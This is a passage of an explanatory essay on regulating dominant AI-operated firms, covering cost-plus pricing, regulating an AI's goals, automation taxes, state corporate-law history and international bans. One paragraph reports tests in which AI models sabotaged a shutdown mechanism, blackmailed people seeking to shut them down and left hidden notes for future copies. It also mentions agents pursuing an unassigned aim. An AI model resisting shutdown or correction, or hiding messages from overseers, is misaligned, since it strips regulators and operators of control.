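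Costs shared between products also make prices hard to regulate. Suppose the bookkeeper's $10 million system also runs an unregulated payroll service. If the regulator assigns half of the system's cost to payroll, the bookkeeping price under the 10% rule is $165. If the firm persuades the regulator to assign it all to bookkeeping, the price is $220, and bookkeeping clients pay for a system that helps the firm undercut its payroll rivals. Crane thinks conventional price control would work poorly for very large AI-driven firms because they would share costs across so many products.

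Crane sees more use for the traditional duty to serve everyone without discrimination. That duty would stop a dominant AI-operated firm from refusing to supply a rival's customers, for example, though the firm could still charge everyone $1,000.

A government could also auction the right to serve the market, an idea the economist Harold Demsetz promoted in a 1968 article, *Why Regulate Utilities?* Companies would compete to offer clients the lowest price, and the winner would serve all 100,000 clients with one system. With enough bidders, the regulator would not need to know any company's costs. The arrangement becomes difficult when the winner later asks for better terms, because replacing it would be disruptive. An AI-operated firm might be easier to replace than a water company if the contract required it to hand over its clients' records to the next winner.

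### Could a regulator set the AI's goals?

Crane would regulate what the firm's AI tries to achieve instead of the firm's prices. The AI would maximise the total gain to society, rather than profit, and divide that gain among shareholders, customers and workers according to a formula. In one example, the AI estimates the benefits of a new medical treatment, invests in the research, produces the drug and sets a price that shares the gain between the firm and its customers. A regulator would approve the AI's goal before the firm used it, and people and other AIs would then monitor what the AI did.

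Letting the dominant firm keep a fixed share of the gain it creates could avoid the worst fault of cost-plus pricing, which is that it gives a firm little reason to cut its costs. Suppose bookkeeping clients would otherwise have to pay a newcomer $1,100. If the dominant firm can serve each client for $200, it creates a gain of $900 per client. If the formula gives the firm 40% of that gain, it earns $360 and charges $560. If it then cuts its cost to $150, it earns $380 and charges $530, so both the firm and its clients benefit.

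Someone still has to choose the formula. Crane wants democratically accountable oversight, but the bookkeeper would lobby hard for a larger share of the gain, because each percentage point is worth $900,000 a year to it. It would also argue about how to measure the gain, since convincing the regulator that the alternative cost $1,500 would raise the price from $560 to $720.

The power to set the formula could itself be dangerous if the firm ran much of the economy. Rohin Shah, in the comments on *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, was less worried about companies than about a government that gained power through AI and was no longer under public control. An official who could redirect the AI of a giant conglomerate would have far more power than one who could only fine the company. Publishing the formula and requiring the legislature to approve changes would reduce this danger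 but not remove it.

Verifying the AI's goals would be hard too, since a language model has no written objective to inspect. A regulator could judge the results by checking whether customers and workers receive their shares. But it would need reliable figures for costs and benefits, and the need for those figures already makes price regulation difficult. Crane says that regulators would need AI tools as capable as the firm's. If the dominant firm were also the leading AI developer, the regulator might have to rent those tools from the firm it regulates.

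The AI might also resist correction. Hadfield and Koh cite tests in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a mechanism for shutting it down and a Claude model tended to blackmail people it believed were trying to shut it down. Claude also tried to leave hidden notes for future copies of itself when it expected to lose its memory. The tests put 2025 models in artificial situations, so they don't show how often a business agent would resist. But a regulator that wanted to change a firm's goals would need the AI to accept this kind of intervention. The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face also showed that hundreds of agents can pursue an aim that nobody gave them.

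If the agents departed from their approved goal, the regulator might have to suspend them. Suspending the only bookkeeping firm would leave 100,000 businesses without bookkeeping, and the firm would know that the regulator was reluctant to do that. With ten firms, the regulator could suspend one and send its 10,000 clients to the other nine. The regulator could require a single firm to keep an older, approved system ready to take over, but keeping a second company in business would cost about the same and would also give the regulator another set of prices and costs to compare.

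### Why competitors automate more than a monopolist

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas give an unusual argument against breaking up a monopoly. In their model, an industry's workers are also its customers. When a monopolist replaces workers, it bears the whole resulting fall in spending, while one of ten equal firms bears only a tenth of the fall it causes.

Their formula for the share of tasks that each firm automates is:

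share automated = (s − d/N)/k

Here s is the saving from automating a task, d is the spending the industry loses, N is the number of firms, and k measures how quickly the cost of fitting AI into further tasks rises. The share cannot go below 0 or above 1. In the earlier example, s is $70, d is $35 and k is $100. The $35 comes from a $100 wage, on the assumption that displaced workers recover 30% of their lost income and that workers spend half their income in the industry.

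| Number of firms | Tasks automated | Profit gained per 100 tasks | Tax per automated task that removes the excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | $613 | $0 |
| 2 | 52.5% | $459 | $17.50 |
| 10 | 66.5% | $116 | $31.50 |
| Very many | 70% | almost nothing | $35 |

Half of the possible increase in automation comes from splitting one firm into two. A government that broke up a monopoly to lower prices could therefore speed up job losses considerably, even if it created only one competitor. Mergers would reduce automation. If five of the ten firms merged, the new company would automate 52.5% of its tasks instead of 66.5%.

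Knowing about the problem does not solve it. Each firm earns more by automating whatever its rivals do, so it has a reason to break any voluntary agreement to hold back. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas compared six policies and found that only a tax on each automated task removes the excess completely. With ten firms, their formulas give these results for the example:

| Policy | Tasks automated | Excess over what is best for the firms jointly |
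|---|---|---|
| No policy | 66.5% | 31.5 points |
| Universal basic income from general taxation | 66.5% | 31.5 points |
| Tax on profits | 66.5% | 31.5 points |
| Workers receive all profits | 63.6% | 28.6 points |
| Five of the ten firms agree to hold back | 59.5% on average | 24.5 points |
| Retraining doubles the income workers recover | 68% | 18 points |
| Tax of $31.50 per automated task | 35% | none |

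A basic income raises a firm's sales by the same amount whether or not the firm automates, so it doesn't change the decision to automate. A profit tax doesn't either, because a firm that keeps half of each extra dollar of profit still gains by earning it. Retraining leads to slightly more automation but makes it less harmful, since displaced workers have more to spend. The government could pay for retraining with revenue from the automation tax, which would allow it to lower the tax later.

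A government could therefore both promote competition and protect jobs by breaking up the monopoly and taxing automation. The tax would be $17.50 per task if there are two successor firms and $31.50 if there are ten.

### When the conflict matters

The conflict is probably small in most single markets, because workers such as bookkeepers usually spend little of their pay on what their own industry sells. If workers spent 1% of their income in the industry instead of half, a monopolist would automate 69.3% of tasks, and a very large number of competitors would automate 70%. The argument is much stronger for a conglomerate that sells workers much of what they buy. Even then, splitting a firm with a tenth of every market would change little, because the firm already ignores nine-tenths of the damage.

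The monopolist's restraint also depends on AI being difficult to introduce. In the example, if k fell from $100 to $35, a monopolist would automate every task, just as competitors would. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also hold each firm's output fixed, so their monopolist cannot cut production to raise its price. A real monopolist might do so, and would then need fewer workers.

Another objection is that the lost spending may return through borrowing. If owners save more of their income than workers do, interest rates should fall until other people borrow and spend the savings. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that this adjustment would remove the case for a corrective tax in an economy without frictions. They think the adjustment could fail in practice if interest rates are already near zero or if displaced workers cannot borrow.

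Imas and colleagues describe how monopoly and job losses could arrive together. In one of their examples, small human-run firms survive beside AI firms until the agents coordinate well enough for a firm to grow without limit. Large AI-only firms then undercut the human employers, and wages fall to what people could earn outside the industry. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's monopolist starts with a human workforce and decides how much of it to keep. An AI-operated firm that wins a market from human companies never employed those companies' workers, and the workers' lost spending would restrain it only if its own sales fell as a result.

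### What to tax when few jobs remain

A tax on automated tasks works best for companies that are replacing employees, because their payroll records show how many people used to do the work. It is harder to apply to a new AI-operated firm that has never employed anyone, because tax inspectors would have to estimate how many people a company staffed by humans would have needed for the same work. If the tax covered only established companies, the new firm would gain an advantage over firms that still employed people.

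A tax on computing would cover both, but would not by itself limit a firm's size. If agents coordinate well enough that a giant firm needs fewer of them per client, it would pay less per client under a flat tax than a small rival would. A rate that rose with a firm's total computing could discourage growth, but it would also encourage the firm to buy finished work from suppliers instead of running its own agents. Either tax would fall on useful research that replaces no workers as well as on automation.

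If AI eventually does almost all the work, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas recommend a basic income funded by a tax on profits. There would be no excess automation left to correct, and the remaining problem would be former workers' lack of wages. A 50% tax on the unregulated bookkeeper's $80 million profit would raise $40 million a year to distribute. But the firm's most profitable price would still be $1,000, so its clients would keep paying five times what the service costs to provide unless a rival or regulator forced the price down.

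## Could one country impose such limits alone?

A country with a large market could control what AI-operated firms sell to its people, but it could not stop them from growing elsewhere. American states were in a similar position in the late nineteenth century, when companies could avoid one state's limits on size by registering in another. Those limits eventually disappeared, though the states kept a good deal of power over what outside companies did within their borders.

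### Why governments restrain companies at all

Rohin Shah's first response to *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* was that existing institutions already stop companies from gaining too much power. Shah saw no strong reason to expect that to change.

Wei Dai argued that rivalry between countries would work against such limits if AI-operated firms become more efficient as they grow and merge. Companies that get too big today tend to make an economy less efficient, because they charge monopoly prices and cost a lot to coordinate. A country that restrains them gains on its rivals, and Dai thought this rivalry had pushed governments into creating antitrust law and similar institutions. Restraining firms that become more efficient with size would instead put a country at a disadvantage, though the institutions might last for a while through inertia. Dai soon added that some of the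 support for these institutions must come from people who fear concentrated power, and that this support would remain.

Shah thought domestic politics explained most of it. Dai replied that many people in the West had wanted to adopt central planning when the Soviet economy looked as if it might outperform theirs. Shah agreed that military rivalry could force a country to follow a more efficient one, but doubted that anything else would. An inefficient country survives where an inefficient company would go bankrupt. Its voters may elect a new government, but governments then compete to please voters rather than to maximise output.

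Dai answered that the slower country would survive but lose resources and bargaining power, until it had little influence over humanity's long-term future. Shah pointed out that governments would act on this only if they looked that far ahead, considered this argument and felt sure of it. Dai conceded that the model was too simple and suggested more immediate pressures: leaders and voters want power and prestige abroad, authoritarian governments already tend to centralise, and some countries have only weak laws against economic concentration.

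Dai and Shah did not discuss how much a size limit would reduce output, though the strength of Dai's argument depends on it. In one of the earlier examples from the model by Imas and colleagues, a firm of 17 workers produced about 6% less per worker than a firm of 174. A country that gave up 6% of its output would stay about three years behind a rival if both grew by 2% a year, and voters might accept that lag. If the limit instead cut annual growth from 3% to 2%, the rival's economy would be 10% larger after ten years and twice as large after about seventy.

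Voters' attitudes give Shah's view some support. *Should AIs be people too?* (Brakel, 2026) cites a June 2026 poll in which 77% of registered American voters said that AI should always be a tool under human control. Only 11% thought advanced AI should eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood. But the pollsters did not ask whether people would accept higher prices to keep AI-operated firms small.

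### If the economy doubled every few weeks

Dai's argument is strongest if AI makes economies grow much faster than today. Shulman (2010) examined such a case in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*. The workers are emulations, which are software copies of human brains. Some form "superorganisms", groups whose members will accept deletion to further the group's aims. A superorganism could save a worker's state when it is most alert, run a copy from that state for an hour, then delete the copy and start another from the same state. Shulman thought this might increase output severalfold on short tasks.

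A government could restrict AI-operated firms at home, but Shulman argued that a country with laxer rules could quickly gain overwhelming economic and military power. He expected that economies might be doubling every few weeks by then. Suppose two economies start out the same size, and the laxer country's doubles every four weeks while the stricter country's takes eight. After a year, the laxer country's economy is about 90 times the size of the other. Stricter countries might abandon their rules to keep up, or the laxer country might disarm them.

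Dai thought the argument might apply even more strongly to AI. Emulations of different people differ in values as well as skills, so a group has to choose between using the best worker for each task and keeping everyone's aims the same. Copies of one AI could specialise without that conflict. No current evidence on teams of agents suggests growth of this kind, so Shulman's case is a reason to watch growth rates rather than assume limits would fail today.

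In a related discussion, the commenter Raemon was more worried about delay. Raemon guessed, from news reports, that the American government takes about ten years to respond to a new technology. Raemon thought one or more companies might gain unprecedented power within two or three years, and might have captured the government's regulators by the time it chose a response. Shah found this plausible but would have bet against it. Another participant suggested that a company could move to a poor and easily corrupted country and run automated mines and factories there with a few human figureheads. American antitrust agencies could not reach it there, at least until it tried to sell to Americans.

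### When companies could choose their state

An American company has to register in a state, and that state's law governs its internal affairs. Many states once used these laws to keep companies small. New York capped the capital of most business corporations at $2 million until 1881 and at $5 million until 1890. States commonly limited a company's life to 20, 30 or 50 years, allowed it to pursue only certain purposes and barred it from owning shares in other companies.

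This history comes from Justice Louis Brandeis's dissent in *Louis K. Liggett Co. v. Lee* (1933). The Supreme Court struck down a Florida tax on chain stores, mainly because the rate rose when a chain had stores in more than one county. Brandeis wanted to show that limits on corporate size had been normal for most of American history, and that states had given them up under pressure from each other.

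American states once competed for company registrations by loosening their rules, in what Brandeis called a race of "laxity". New Jersey began letting companies own other companies in 1888, and later made clear that a company registered there could do all its business elsewhere. By 1904 the country's seven largest trusts, with combined capital of more than $2.5 billion, were all registered in New Jersey. New York removed its cap in 1890. Two years later its governor approved a special charter for General Electric, on the grounds that the company would otherwise register in New Jersey.

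*Jurisdictional Competition and Corporate Law* (2025) describes how Governor Woodrow Wilson's 1913 reforms in New Jersey drove companies to Delaware, which had copied New Jersey's earlier, permissive law. New Jersey soon backed away from the reforms, but Delaware kept its lead.

Argentina now hopes to attract AI companies in a similar way. President Milei wants to deregulate AI, cut taxes and let machines run companies, according to Jaureguy (2026), in *Milei permitirá que "corporaciones no humanas" sean dirigidas por IA*. The bill would still require a human administrator or representative, but a small country could offer to drop that requirement too.

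### Was it really a race to the bottom?

Lamoreaux (2023) argues in *Antimonopoly and State Regulation of Corporations in the Gilded Age* that historians have greatly exaggerated the race among states to loosen corporate law. Fifteen years after New Jersey changed its law, only 13 states had made mergers easier and only six allowed companies to hold shares in other companies. Twenty-two still limited how long a company could exist, and seven still capped its capital. Only small states could earn enough from registration fees, relative to their budgets, to make competing worthwhile.

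But the caps did disappear. Lamoreaux compares seven industrial states, and none of the modern company laws they passed between 1890 and 1933 limited a company's capital. Lamoreaux thinks the states were mostly updating their laws for an economy in which businesses had grown. This explanation should worry supporters of size limits as much as Brandeis's does, because it means lawmakers may drop a cap just because large firms have become normal.

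Lamoreaux's evidence on antitrust enforcement favours Shah. Prosecutions faded mainly in states where big companies had large investments they could not move. If states had been lenient because they feared companies would leave, prosecutions should have faded most where companies could move most easily. Enforcement lasted longest in the West, where farmers had more political power.

States also found ways to control companies incorporated elsewhere. From 1884, Massachusetts required them to register and to name a state official who could receive lawsuits on their behalf. Ten years later it barred them from any business forbidden to its own companies. Pennsylvania could imprison people who acted as agents for unregistered companies. New York expelled the American Ice Company in 1911, after a court convicted it of breaking the state's antitrust law. Wyoming's 1889 constitution restricted each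 corporation to "one general line or department of business", a sector restriction covering the whole economy.

A US state could lose control of how a company was organised and still control what it did locally. The states had less freedom than a country has, because the Supreme Court would not let them obstruct trade with other states. Trade agreements constrain countries in a similar way, but less strictly.

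### What a large market can do alone

Competition law already applies to foreign firms if their conduct affects the domestic market. In the 1945 Alcoa case, Judge Learned Hand ruled that the Sherman Act covered a cartel agreement made abroad if the parties meant to affect American imports and succeeded. In 2001 the European Commission stopped General Electric from buying Honeywell, although both companies were American and the US government had cleared the deal. An AI-operated firm could not avoid European merger control or the rules on dominant firms by registering in Argentina.

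This reach helps antitrust regulators, but the law has the same gaps abroad as at home, since a foreign firm that wins customers with better agents may have done nothing illegal. Remedies are also harder to impose. A regulator can fine a foreign firm or make it sell a local subsidiary, but it needs another government's help to split a company whose agents, chips and owners are all overseas.

A national cap on market share could favour large foreign firms. Suppose no bookkeeper may serve more than 30,000 of a country's 100,000 businesses. A domestic firm at the cap spends $433 per client. A foreign firm that is also at the cap but has another 970,000 clients in other countries spreads the cost of its $10 million system over a million clients, so it spends only $110 per client. The cap holds both firms to the same local share, but the foreign firm has far more profit to spend on lobbying or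 on entering other industries.

A country could counter this by basing a charge on a firm's worldwide size. In the 1930s, Louisiana taxed each chain store in the state at a rate that rose with the chain's total number of stores nationwide. A chain with up to ten stores paid $10 per Louisiana store, and a chain with more than 500 paid $550. The Supreme Court upheld the tax in 1937. A licence fee for AI-operated firms that rose with their global revenue would similarly discourage them from growing large, without other governments' cooperation.

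Conditions on market access work particularly well for sector restrictions. A country can license a foreign firm to sell insurance and refuse to let it sell houses. It has less control over what the firm does in other countries. When the United States extended its separation of banking and commerce to foreign banks in 1978, it made exceptions for many of the businesses they owned abroad. Under such a rule, an AI conglomerate could hold a tenth of every foreign market and still sell only insurance to Americans. The rule would protect Americans from its dominance at home, but not from the influence its wealth could buy.

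A country can also require a foreign firm to appoint a local person who is accountable for its conduct, which is a small human-staffing requirement. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online intermediaries based outside the EU to name a legal representative there, who can be liable if the company breaks the Act. But the representative may be another company, and even a human representative would achieve little without access to the AI agents' records and the power to suspend local sales.

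The firm should also have to keep money in the country. Brakel warns that a company could leave its riskiest decisions to a separate AI entity and let that entity fail when something goes wrong. A deposit large enough to pay likely claims would protect local victims better than a representative with few assets.

### When only the output crosses the border

Human-staffing requirements are the hardest limits for one country to impose alone. In the earlier example, a rule that a person must spend a minute on every decision raised the bookkeeper's cost from $200 to $409 per client. A foreign firm with the same system and no reviewers could charge $300 and take every client. The country would lose the reviewers' jobs and the bookkeeping firm, and its businesses would depend on agents that no human checked.

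A charge of $209 per client on foreign bookkeeping would remove the foreign firms' advantage. Clients could pay the charge themselves, since a service delivered over the internet doesn't pass through customs. European businesses already account for value added tax this way on services they buy from abroad.

Goods raise a different problem, because nobody can tell from a shoe whether a person designed it. An AI-operated manufacturer could also sell through an exporter with plenty of human staff. The EU faced a similar problem with its carbon border charge on imports such as steel and cement. If an importer lacks reliable data on a producer's emissions, the EU can use a default figure. A country with a staffing charge could likewise assume that no people helped make a product unless the producer supplied payroll records for the whole supply chain. This would heavily burden honest exporters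 in poor countries, and their governments would probably challenge it under trade law.

Sector restrictions share this weakness to a lesser degree. If a conglomerate exports shoes, cars and furniture through three separate companies, a regulator has to trace their owners through foreign registers, some of which may be secret.

### An international ban

Dean Ball suggested in 2026 that wholly autonomous companies may need an international ban, even though he usually thinks democratic governments should respond to problems rather than anticipate them. Ball was a White House adviser and the main staff drafter of America's AI Action Plan, according to Mounk in *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI*. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Ball also worried about dangerous imbalances of power if AI companies were worth $50 trillion.

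Such a ban would first need a definition of a wholly autonomous company:

| A company is autonomous if it has | How inspectors could check | What would escape the ban |
|---|---|---|
| No human owners | Trace ownership to the end of each chain | Any AI-operated firm with human shareholders |
| No human directors or managers | Check company registers | A firm with one nominal director |
| Almost no human workers for its revenue | Compare payroll and tax records | A firm that pays people to do nothing |
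| No human control over major decisions | Examine the agents' records | A firm whose managers approve everything |

The first definition would cover the extreme version of Milei's plan. Harari quotes Milei as writing that human shareholders would be possible but not necessary. Only the last definition deals with who actually runs the company, and it is the hardest to verify. None of these definitions limits size, so a treaty meant to do that would also need a threshold for revenue or for a firm's share of the world economy. It would have to cover state-owned firms too, or governments could build giant firms themselves while forbidding private owners to do so.

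Nuclear inspectors can look for physical material, and the International Atomic Energy Agency treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. Inspectors of an AI-operated firm would have no comparable material to measure. The firm could also switch from human approval to full autonomy in an afternoon, so an annual inspection would show little about how it operates the rest of the year. Inspectors would need continuous access to the AI agents' records, which contain trade secrets and perhaps military secrets.

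Shulman proposed a way for countries that distrust each other to carry out inspections. Each would supply copies of its own emulated workers to a joint monitoring team, which would run inside open-source software that protected it from tampering. The team could send only short, public messages, and the software would regularly return its members to an earlier saved state, so they could not take secrets back to their own countries. AI auditors could work similarly. They would read a firm's records, report whether a human had made the required decisions, and then lose their memory of the rest. Each country would have to trust that the others had not trained the auditors to overlook violations.

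A worldwide agreement also looks distant. Only seven countries have joined all the main AI governance efforts considered in *Silicon Sovereigns*, a review essay on AI and international law, and more than a hundred have joined none. But an agreement among the largest markets might be enough if its members refused to buy from autonomous companies elsewhere.

The global minimum tax uses a similar method. More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 that large multinationals should pay at least 15% tax on their profits, and if one country charges less, others can collect the difference as a top-up tax. A tax haven therefore gains little by staying out. The United States had more bargaining power than a tax haven, and in January 2026 the participating countries agreed to exempt American multinationals from most of these top-up taxes. A ban on autonomous companies could be weakened by a similar exemption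 if the country with the largest AI-operated firms refused to accept it.
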